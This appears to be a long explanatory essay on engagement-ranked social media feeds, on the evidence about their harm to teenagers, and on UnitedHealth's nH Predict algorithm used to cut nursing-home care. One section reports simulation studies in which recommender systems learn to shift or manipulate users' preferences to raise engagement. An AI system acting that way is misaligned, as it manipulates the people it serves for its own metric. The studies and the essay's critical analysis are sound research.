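Facebook's survey results conflicted with its behavioural data. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that this could happen even to a platform that cared only about its users' welfare. They compare such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

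Their model divides each user into two selves. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. System 1 only reacts to the item on the screen. After each item, with probability $p$, system 1 wants another and the user scrolls on without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. While system 2 is interested, an item is worth $\bar{v}$ to it on average, and its interest survives each item with probability $q$. For each item viewed, the user gives up $W$, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

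On average system 2 enjoys $1/(1-q)$ items. It would then like to leave, but system 1 keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items, which bring no benefit and cost $W$ each. The expected value of a visit, $S$, and its expected length, $T$, are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the value would be negative, system 2 never opens the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content. With $\bar{v}=2$ and $W=1$, the formulas give these results:

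| Content | $p$ | $q$ | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will bear | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

In the last two rows the visits are equally long, but one user gains nothing and the other gains twice as much as at the start. A platform that measured only the length of visits could not tell the two cases apart. If it kept making the content more moreish, engagement would climb steadily until the user suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

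Moreish content is not always bad for people, since they may also value it. Suppose $\bar{v}$ rises from 2 by the same amount as $p$. The value of a visit then grows from 5 to about 6.5 when $p$ is 0.55, and drops to zero when $p$ is 0.90. As in the ten-unit example, engagement is a good guide to value for the first part of the range and a bad one after that.

The model is theoretical, so it cannot show how often real users stay longer than they would like. It also assumes that people can judge what a visit is worth to them before they open the app, and that their tastes stay fixed. Real platforms have more data than the length of visits, and the paper argues that even a small amount of extra data could help them work out which kind of content they are serving.

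*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) uses a similar division, in which each item on a list of options has some lasting value, or enrichment, and some immediate pull. In this model, adding an item can make people worse off, even though a longer list normally gives them a better chance of finding something they like. This happens when the new item is tempting but unrewarding and draws them away from something better.

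### Trying to steer the feed

If behaviour trains the feed, users might retrain it by ignoring what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models what that would take. In the model, a user's deliberate "system 2" determines whether they open an item, but their impulsive "system 1" determines how long they stay with it, and the algorithm aims to maximise the time they spend.

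Suppose a tempting video keeps a user watching for ten minutes on average, and one she would value more keeps her watching for five. If she always opens the valued kind, switching to it increases her watch time only once she refuses the tempting kind more than half the time. Each time she refuses, she misses whatever she would have enjoyed in that video, and the better recommendations come only later. Steering the algorithm therefore benefits only users who look far enough ahead. Shirali proves that there is a critical horizon below which the algorithm in effect trains the user. Other users' habits also affect the outcome, because the algorithm has to infer from her choices which type of user she is.

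This is much easier if she can click an extra button that brings her no benefit, because the click signals that she dislikes the item without requiring her to stop using the feed. The proofs assume an algorithm that responds optimally to its users, so they don't establish how many refusals or clicks a real feed would need.

Some people also try to change what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of such platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided posts to influence other people's feeds. The paper's model shows how a group with mainstream tastes can help a minority by engaging with niche items that the system would otherwise overlook. A test on data from the book site Goodreads supported this, although the coordination was simulated and involved 80% of the users who mainly read the most popular books. These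 campaigns are often meant as protests against the algorithm, but they can benefit a platform that profits from engagement, because the protesters engage more than they otherwise would.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Emotional or hostile posts often get more engagement. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents. But this doesn't show what a ranking algorithm adds, because users may have chosen to follow angry accounts.

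Milli and colleagues designed their audit to separate the two. In February 2023 they recruited 806 adult Twitter users in the United States, who each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without first seeing them in their feeds. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

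The results below are in standard deviations of the chronological feed, so each difference is relative to that feed's ordinary variation.

| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
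| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The effect on anger is much larger than the effect on satisfaction. Readers liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, but they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so on politics it held people's attention with tweets they said they did not want.

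The researchers also re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The top ten contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and hostility than Twitter's selection. The drawback was that hostility fell mostly because readers saw fewer tweets from political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on opponents remained about as common. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such attacks made them much rarer without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them. A larger pool might have contained civil posts from opponents that readers would have welcomed.

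The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's US users, and participants rated 20 tweets in a row, which is not how people normally read them. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. Participants probably followed some accounts because the algorithm had shown them those accounts, which would make the two feeds more alike and hide part of the algorithm's influence.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, later found a similar gap with a different measure. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values that posts expressed. They then correlated the ranking of values in users' answers with the ranking in posts, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.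 The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30, but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts ran slightly against their values, at −0.15. For Republicans the second figure was close to zero, and slightly positive in a repeat of the study, so the mismatch was mainly among Democrats.

### Creators adapt to the score

A change in the ranking weights also soon changes what people post, because those who write posts for a living track how well their posts do. Posts that earn more points reach more people, so their writers produce more like them and rivals copy them. Eventually even a chronological feed fills up with such posts. This is a case of Goodhart's law in which other people respond to a measure for their own ends, as the rat catchers did in Hanoi.

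The evidence from Facebook is direct but mostly anecdotal. In the autumn of 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while videos and articles on self-care struggled. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Peretti had a stake, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of that year.

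Political parties told Facebook much the same. One party in Poland estimated that the new formula had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative, according to an internal report from April 2019. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, so the rise could have happened under any formula. The parties' accounts are better evidence because they describe a decision and the reason for it, though politicians may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for their own negativity.

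*Recommendation and Temptation* models this loop by having creators decide how tempting or enriching to make their work after they see what people consume. Its proposed recommender steers users towards more enriching items, which would give creators a reason to make more of them. No platform has yet shown that its creators would respond this way.

### Users' tastes may shift

A feed may also change what its users want, which researchers call induced preference shift. This differs from wrongly predicting a fixed taste, because the prediction becomes true after the feed acts on it.

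Suppose someone clicks on 20 of every 100 cookery posts and 15 of every 100 posts about crime. A feed that maximises only the chance of the next click will show her cookery. Now suppose that seeing 100 crime posts would worry her enough that she would click on 30 of the next 100. A feed that maximises clicks over all 200 posts will show her only crime, because that produces 45 clicks and cookery would produce 40. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting her to worry. A feed with fixed weights does not select crime posts for the later clicks they would bring, though it may still shift her tastes by accident.

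Two studies examine this incentive in simulations. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that changing the training method can lead a system that had only predicted its users to start changing them to improve its results. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) studied recommenders that plan over many steps and so gain from making users easier to satisfy. Penalising shifts in users' preferences discouraged manipulation while still producing engagement. In both studies, the researchers had to write the rules for how simulated users' tastes change, so neither study can show how easily a feed could change a real person's tastes.

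Evidence from real platforms is weaker. Epstein and colleagues found that people mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but that Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not. X's published code weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The feed may therefore show a user who argues with a post more posts like it, and her replies to those may bring still more. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test. Their data on individual behaviour came from only 149 people and 961 likes, reposts and replies. Even if the explanation is right, the user's tastes may not have changed, since the loop requires only that she keep replying.

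Guess and colleagues (2023), whose work Milli and colleagues discuss, tested whether ranking algorithms had lasting effects on people's attitudes in an experiment on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. They found no significant effect on how people felt about the other political side between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. This is evidence against a rapid shift in political feeling, at least among adults, but it doesn't rule out slower effects. The experiment also couldn't detect effects that come through creators, who kept writing for the ranked feeds that everyone else was still using.

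## What the evidence shows about recommender feeds and teenagers

Three claims about social media need separate evidence: that using it harms teenagers, that ranking posts for engagement causes the harm, and that the companies knew. Critics often treat them as one. But an app might hurt teenagers through messages from strangers, which no ranking formula selects, and a company might know that its youngest users are unhappy without knowing why. The best-known experiments compare people who have an app with people who have given it up, so they test whether use does harm but cannot isolate the effect of ranking. Outsiders have learned what the companies knew largely from whistleblowers and from lawyers suing the companies.

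### How a feed might harm a teenager

The simplest way a feed can harm teenagers is by keeping them up late. A girl opens an app at bedtime, the feed never ends, and she falls asleep later than she intended. The next day she is tired and finds it harder to concentrate or recover from a bad mood. Half of American teenage girls told the Pew Research Center that social media hurt their sleep, according to Haidt and Rausch (2026) in *Social media is harming adolescents*. Haidt and Rausch present their essay as the case for the prosecution and urge readers to consult their critics as well.

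Brief curiosity can lead to repeated exposure to one kind of post. A girl pauses on a video about dieting, the app shows her more of them, and each one she watches counts as further interest. If she already worries about her weight, these videos may harm her more than they would a friend who doesn't. This process depends on ranking, because pausing on a post in a purely chronological feed has no effect on what comes next.

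Social comparison happens even without an algorithm, because people post their best photographs and their parties, and viewers compare these with their own ordinary evenings. Ranking may make this worse by putting the most admired pictures first. K.G.M., the young woman who sued Meta and YouTube, testified that she constantly compared herself with others and used beauty filters to change how she looked, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). She also said that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had.

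Teenagers often come into contact with strangers through private messages and friend suggestions. Arturo Béjar, a whistleblower who led research at Instagram, disclosed an internal survey of more than 200,000 users. Of those aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, and 28% said they had witnessed bullying. A feed that recommends a teenager's posts to adults could contribute to these advances, but reordering the posts she sees would not stop the messages.

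Ranking is also only one of several features that critics blame, and these features work in different ways. In *What to know about Meta trial over youth mental health* (Grasso, 2026), Susan Drucker, a lawyer and professor at Hofstra University, says the plaintiffs' complaint is about infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and "algorithmic engagement".

| Feature | What it controls | Could a chronological feed have it too? |
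|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Which posts appear, and in what order | No |
| Infinite scroll | Whether the feed ever comes to an end | Yes |
| Autoplay | Whether the next video starts without a tap | Yes |
| Notifications | When the app calls an absent user back | Yes |

The features probably strengthen one another. An endless feed is harder to leave when the next post is hard to resist. A study that removes the whole app therefore cannot determine how much of the harm comes from each feature.

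### Correlations and the dispute over their size

Thousands of surveys have asked young people how long they spend on social media and how they feel. Haidt and Rausch consider an analysis of 10,904 British 14-year-olds one of the most careful. Those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour. Roughly a quarter of the girls and a tenth of the boys were in the heavier-use group.

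Sceptics cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, which pooled 226 studies and found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and wellbeing. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Mark Zuckerberg defended his company before the US Senate using a National Academies report that relied on this meta-analysis. Haidt and Rausch object that its wellbeing measure mixes depression and anxiety with different things, such as people's social lives. When Hancock and colleagues analysed the two conditions separately, they found correlations of 0.18 for anxiety and 0.13 for depression.

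Both camps can therefore cite the same paper. Squaring the correlations shows that use goes along with about 3% of the variation between people in anxiety and less than 2% in depression. This is compatible with a doubled risk among the heaviest users, because many other things affect depression and most teenagers are not at either extreme. Haidt and Rausch also compare risks within the British data, where heavy use among girls went with 2.65 times the risk of depression, compared with 2.45 times for sleeping less than seven hours and 1.22 times for poverty.

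None of these numbers shows what causes what. A teenager who is already depressed may stay in their room and scroll, and one who is awake at night for some other reason may reach for their phone. Studies that follow teenagers over time help, and some have found that heavy use predicts about twice the later risk of depression. But bullying at school could lead a child first to spend more time online and then to become depressed. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) used both survey data and a randomised experiment on the same people. It found that the usual statistical methods for surveys gave errors in unpredictable directions, so a correlation can understate harm as well as exaggerate it.

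Comparisons over time have a similar weakness, because many other things changed in the same years. Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories, and rose significantly only in South Korea. Haidt and Rausch think the move to social media was a substantial cause of such declines, but they accept that this is harder to establish than whether the apps are safe today. In *thefacebook and mental health trends*, Eckles (2023) criticises graphs that merely mark the year a technology arrived with a vertical line.

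### When Facebook reached American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it admitted the general public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, treated this as a natural experiment. They combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national survey of students' health. In its simplest form, their method compares the change at colleges that had just gained Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that were still waiting:

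$$\text{effect} = \left(Y^{\text{FB}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{FB}}_{\text{before}}\right) - \left(Y^{\text{waiting}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{waiting}}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $Y$ is the average score on an index of poor mental health. The subtraction removes lasting differences between colleges, along with anything that affected all students at once.

Facebook's arrival worsened the index by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a rise in depression from 25 to 27 students in every hundred, and to about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at greatest risk of mental illness, and it grew with the length of exposure. Because whole colleges joined at once, the estimate also includes the effect of having friends on Facebook, which an experiment on isolated individuals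 would not measure.

The method assumes that both groups of colleges would have changed in parallel without Facebook. Eckles, who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, doubts this, because the earliest colleges were places like Harvard and the last group included many community colleges. Students at the early colleges already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, and the gap was about as large as the effect the study attributes to Facebook. Leaving out the earliest group lowers the estimate to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040, which is no longer statistically significant, and leaving out the last group also removes significance. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin replied that dropping the early colleges could bias the estimate downwards, since their students were more vulnerable and had used Facebook for longer. Eckles did not assess another analysis in their paper, which avoids comparing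 places like Harvard with community colleges by comparing students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time.

The study covers early Facebook, which had no news feed, so if its estimate is right, a social network harmed students without any engagement ranking. Social comparison is the most likely explanation. The harm was greater for students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, and who were more likely to see parties they had missed. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not their beliefs about other drugs, which fits what people were posting at the time.

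### Experiments that take the app away

Allcott and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind in the weeks before the 2020 US election. The participants were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The others received $25 for staying off for only the first week. At the end, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

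Giving up Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th. Giving up Instagram improved it by 0.041. For comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 on average. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) stresses that the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they tested.

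The Instagram effect was largest for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111, and less than half as large in every other group. This matches the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the evidence that the groups differed was only suggestive ($p = 0.062$). The Facebook effect, by contrast, was larger for people over 35.

Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it but no measurably less time on their phones, because they moved to other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. The Instagram experiment therefore compared Instagram with its competitors rather than with being offline, so it may understate the apps' combined harm. The tracking data also suggests that any improvement came from something particular to Instagram and not from less screen time. Fewer than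 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and it ran during an election campaign, which is an unusual time to measure mood.

*Social media detox and youth mental health*, published in 2025, found much larger changes. Of 373 young adults with an average age of 21, 295 chose to take a week off five platforms. Their anxiety symptoms fell by 16.1% and their depression symptoms by 24.8%, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations each. But the study had no randomly assigned control group, as several psychologists pointed out in The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025). People who choose a detox probably expect it to make them feel better.

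None of these studies focused on school-age teenagers, and the evidence on minors is harder to interpret. Twenge, a psychologist who recommends a minimum age of 16 for social media, told a Senate committee that a randomised trial among Danish families shows the link is causal. But the families sharply cut their children's leisure screen time for two weeks, not just social media, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of social media, let alone that of a ranked feed.

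*Social media restriction pilots* (2026) describes research on 13- to 17-year-olds commissioned by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. For a month, families tried a limit of 15 minutes a day per app, a curfew from 9 pm to 7 am, or the complete removal of selected apps. ICTbusiness' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions* reports that the study followed 309 households, and that participants in all three groups described better sleep and concentration, more time to study and more contact with their families. The study was qualitative, so these are families' accounts rather than measured effects. Participants under the curfew reported better sleep even though it did not change how feeds were ranked.

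Two trials may provide better evidence. According to a trial registration copied by the site Syfrah, a field experiment began in September 2024 and is due to enrol 500 children aged 11 to 14. ISRCTN's *NOMO app and teenage social media use* (2025) describes a completed randomised trial of an app that encourages pupils in England and Wales to use social media less.

Experiments that take one teenager at a time off social media may still miss part of the effect. Haidt's newsletter, After Babel, gives the hypothetical case of a 12-year-old girl who spent five hours a day on Instagram in 2011, when none of her friends used it. If it made her anxious, quitting would help. By 2015 most girls her age were on it, and a girl who quit alone might feel better for avoiding the app but worse for being left out. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, whom Haidt and Rausch cite, found that American college students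 wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. If most other students on campus were giving the apps up too, the average fell below zero, meaning that students would on average pay to have everyone quit together.

### How a small average can hide serious harm

An average effect of 0.06 standard deviations is small, but very different groups of teenagers could produce it. The three invented examples below all have this average.

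| What happens to 1,000 teenagers | Average change in wellbeing |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 lose 0.06 | −0.06 |
| 50 lose 1.2 and 950 are unaffected | −0.06 |
| 100 lose 1.2, 300 gain 0.2 and 600 are unaffected | −0.06 |

A loss of 1.2 would take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 12th. In the last example, the app benefits three times as many people as it harms, but it seriously harms one in ten. So sceptics who point to benefits and parents who describe a child's collapse could both be right.

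Social media also has benefits for teenagers. In Pew's survey, 74% of American teenagers said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, 63% said it gave them a creative outlet, and 52% said it made them feel accepted or supported. The British pilots also had social drawbacks for teenagers who relied on Snapchat to keep in touch, according to eMarketer's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*. Haidt and Rausch answer that many teenagers would report benefits from alcohol as well, and that a product is unsafe if it harms a substantial share of its users. That is a reasonable standard for safety, but anyone choosing between a ban and a narrower fix still needs to know who benefits.

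Researchers could distinguish these cases by measuring how much wellbeing varies, as well as its average. If an app badly hurts a few people, wellbeing should vary more among those who keep it than among those who give it up. In the second example, the spread of scores would widen by about 3%, assuming the harm falls equally on happy and unhappy teenagers. In a trial of 500 people split evenly, chance would typically produce a difference in spread of about 6% between the groups, so the trial couldn't detect the harm. An experiment as large as the one by Allcott and colleagues could in principle detect it. They checked whether people with below-average mood at the start benefited more and found no significant difference, but splitting a sample in half is a crude way to look for effects on the most vulnerable 5%.

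John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist and co-author of the detox study, said some participants felt much better while others noticed little change. "The variance was just so tremendous," he said, as quoted in Powers Health's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health* (2025). A harm concentrated in a few people could produce this pattern, but moods also change from week to week, and without a control group nobody can tell how much of the variation came from the break. Switching the same teenager's access off and on several times would give a better answer, because a real effect should come back each time.

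Even in a very large trial, effects on the worst outcomes, such as suicide, would be hard to measure because those outcomes are rare. To study them, researchers would need to link platforms' records of what individual teenagers saw to those teenagers' medical records, with their families' consent, and compare them with similar teenagers who saw something else.

### What ranking adds

In Molly Russell's case, investigators could examine what one teenager had seen. Of the 16,300 Instagram posts she saved, shared or liked in her last six months, 2,100, or about one in eight, were about suicide, self-harm and depression, according to Malay Mail (2023). These figures cover only posts she responded to, so they do not show how many the ranking put in front of her. The coroner, Andrew Walker, found that algorithms had supplied some material she never requested, though his *Regulation 28 Report to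 Prevent Future Deaths* (2022) gives no number. He also found that some of the content discouraged people from talking to those who might have helped them.

Walker did not treat the content as the only cause of her death, and algorithms were one of six concerns he listed. He also listed the lack of age checks and the lack of separate areas for adults and children on the platforms. Her family said in the statement published by Leigh Day that platforms had been "formally held responsible", but an inquest in England establishes how someone died and cannot decide legal liability. The finding is strong evidence that recommended content can contribute to a death, but it does not show how often this happens.

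Auditors can use test accounts to check how quickly a feed narrows. An auditor registers a new TikTok or Instagram account as a 13-year-old, pauses on every video about dieting, and counts how many of the next few hundred videos are about dieting. A second account pauses at random as a baseline. The difference between the two comes from the recommender, because the auditor controls everything else. Such an audit can show that a feed responds to brief interest in a topic by recommending more of it, but not how many real teenagers would behave like the test account or how the videos would affect them.

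Many specialists told The Star that what young people do online seems to matter more than how long they spend there. People usually say this to defend social media, but it also makes ranking more important, because ranking strongly influences what young people see. Other evidence suggests that ranking is not the main source of regret about these platforms. In a survey of Americans aged 18 to 27 that Haidt and Rausch conducted with the Harris Poll, 47% wished TikTok had never existed, 43% said so of Snapchat and 34% of Instagram, but only 15% of YouTube. YouTube ranks videos for engagement and plays them automatically, while people use Snapchat heavily to message friends. If ranking were the main source of regret, one would expect YouTube's figure to be higher than Snapchat's.

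The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues isolated the effect of ranking and found that it made readers angrier, but it measured adults' immediate reactions to single tweets. To find out how ranking affects teenagers, a company could randomly give some of them a chronological feed for several months, leave autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications unchanged, and compare the two groups' sleep and mood. Guess and colleagues used a similar approach in 2020 to study the political attitudes of adults on Facebook and Instagram. Varying autoplay and notifications separately would show whether ranking does more harm when the feed is harder to leave.

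### What the companies knew

Meta has asked teenagers about these harms many times. In one internal study in six countries, a third of teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse, while 22% said it improved them. In another, of 50,590 users in ten countries, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all users. Haidt and Rausch quote the company's researchers as writing that teenagers blamed Instagram, unprompted, for rising anxiety and depression. According to court documents, Meta also surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, and 78% said social media worsened depressive disorders in their patients.

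These surveys show that Meta knew many teenagers and clinicians believed the apps did harm. Those beliefs could be wrong, and teenagers who constantly hear that Instagram is bad for them may repeat it. Showing that the company knew its products caused harm would require something closer to an experiment.

School districts suing Meta and other companies allege that Meta withheld evidence that social media causes harm. Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Meta began a research programme called Project Mercury in 2019 to study, among other things, how its apps affected wellbeing. *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a Reuters story published in Insurance Journal, describes the districts' court filing. According to the filing, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to study people who stopped using Facebook for a week, and they reported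 less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that Meta then stopped the work and did not publish the results, although one researcher insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee allegedly worried that silence would resemble the tobacco industry's conduct. The filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

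Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the allegations rely on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". According to Fast Company, he said online that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", meaning that people who believe Facebook is bad for them will expect to feel better without it and may say that they do.

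That objection is reasonable, and the experiment by Allcott and colleagues was partly designed to meet it. Their control group also gave up the platform for a week, so everyone knew they were in a deactivation study. The researchers admit that expectations could still have influenced the answers, but they also found a small benefit from leaving Facebook, which makes it more plausible that Project Mercury had found something real. Several of them worked for Meta, which had agreed that it could not block publication, so Meta has allowed unfavourable results to appear. When Reuters reported on the filing in November 2025, the documents behind it were not public, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. The Reuters report does not give the ages of Project Mercury's participants, so even a valid result would not necessarily apply to teenagers.

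Haidt and Rausch quote an internal email to Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, that gives Meta's overall goal as "total teen time spent". They also quote a senior data scientist at Meta who was responding to evidence that included people reporting better wellbeing after a month-long break from Facebook. The data scientist wrote that some users seemed addicted, and worried that aiming for more sessions encouraged the company to make the product more addictive "without providing much more value". Grasso notes that psychiatry's main diagnostic manual does not recognise social media addiction, but the concern that sessions could increase while users gained little does not depend on that diagnosis.

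State attorneys general make similar allegations about TikTok. In court filings that Haidt and Rausch quote, an internal TikTok document describes minors as having "minimal ability to self-regulate effectively", and an executive says that children watch because the algorithm is so good, and that this may keep them from sleeping, eating and looking people in the eye. Opposing lawyers selected these excerpts, and one executive's worried remark is not a company's considered view. TikTok did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the school districts' separate filing.

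At K.G.M.'s trial, Meta and Google argued that there is no scientific proof that social media causes mental health problems, and their lawyers pointed to reports in her medical records of abuse at home. Her lawyers showed the jury a Meta document about winning over teenagers by bringing them in "as tweens", and a memo saying that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. Zuckerberg testified that young users' safety had always been a priority, and asked why anyone would keep using an app they did not enjoy. One answer, based on the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, is that people can keep scrolling on impulse after they have stopped getting anything from it.

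## How a length-of-stay prediction becomes a cut-off of care

Unlike a feed, which sorts posts without anyone checking each one, NaviHealth, the care-management company in Frances Walter's case, has several people handle a patient's file before an insurer stops paying for a nursing home. UnitedHealth Group, which owns NaviHealth, says these people make the decisions and that its algorithm, nH Predict, only helps them plan. Former employees say the predicted discharge date became a target they had to meet.

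### Who keeps the money from an avoided day

A Medicare Advantage insurer receives a set sum for each member, so it keeps whatever it does not spend on care. If a nursing home charges a hypothetical $400 a day, the insurer keeps $1,600 more when a patient stays 14 days instead of 18. In traditional Medicare the government pays the bills itself, and a patient who has spent three days in hospital can typically have up to 100 days in a nursing home.

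The government caps the profit Medicare Advantage insurers can keep, which should weaken this incentive. But Spencer Perlman, a health care analyst, told Ross and Herman that insurers avoid the cap by buying companies that provide care, whose profits are not capped. UnitedHealth owns both the largest Medicare Advantage insurer and a network of businesses that treat people at home, where many patients go after leaving a nursing home.

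NaviHealth also stood to gain from shorter stays, because it offered to manage an insurer's patients for the first 60 to 90 days after they left hospital in return for a share of any savings. Patrick Conway, who ran the UnitedHealth division that oversees NaviHealth, reported with colleagues in 2022 that the company saved more than 20% on average per episode of care. That average includes any savings from cutting days of care that patients needed.

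### From a patient's file to an end date

NaviHealth runs nH Predict while a patient is still in hospital, and again when the patient reaches the nursing home. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the diagnoses and answers a series of questions, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon, whether he can read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needs to get to the toilet. The software compares him with similar past patients and within minutes estimates how long he will stay. For one man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated 17 days.

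The report has legitimate uses. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the report also estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much help he will need afterwards and how likely he is to return to hospital. A case manager who expects a patient to go home in two weeks can order safety equipment and arrange home care in time.

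According to the same document, case managers also use nH Predict to help set the date on which they will check whether the patient still qualifies for cover, although UnitedHealth says the schedule ultimately depends on their clinical judgment. So even by the company's account, the forecast influences when someone considers stopping payment. Ross and Herman report that NaviHealth directed case managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the algorithm had projected.

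At the review, the case manager can approve more days but cannot refuse them. If she doubts that the patient still qualifies, she refers the case to a medical director, a licensed physician, who decides whether the patient meets Medicare's criteria. The main criterion is that the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, in practice, only a nursing home can provide. NaviHealth employs about 2,000 case managers and 122 medical directors.

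If the director says no, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage with the date payment will end. Medicare requires at least two days' notice, and a patient who wants a fast appeal must normally ask for it by noon on the day before cover ends. She receives a detailed explanation only if she appeals, so she has to decide whether to appeal before she has seen the full reasons.

An outside contractor decides the fast appeal, and patients who lose can appeal further. Dolores Millam, whose daughter Holly Hennessy made the 100 phone calls, was under doctor's orders to keep her weight off her broken leg for at least six weeks, but the algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. A notice that her cover had ended arrived at 4 pm on a Friday, a couple of days after the predicted date. She lost her first two appeals, and by the time a judge ruled in her favour she had been home for about a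 month.

Patients who win an appeal may gain only a few days. A former case manager told Ross and Herman that a supervisor had directed her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the review could start again. She said another denial almost always followed. Gloria Bent says she defeated two denials while her husband Gary was recovering from brain surgery in 2022. A third came days after her second win, and she lost that appeal. Gary went home with a fever, and the next morning he didn't know who he was. He spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis, though his case doesn't show that leaving the nursing home caused the infection.

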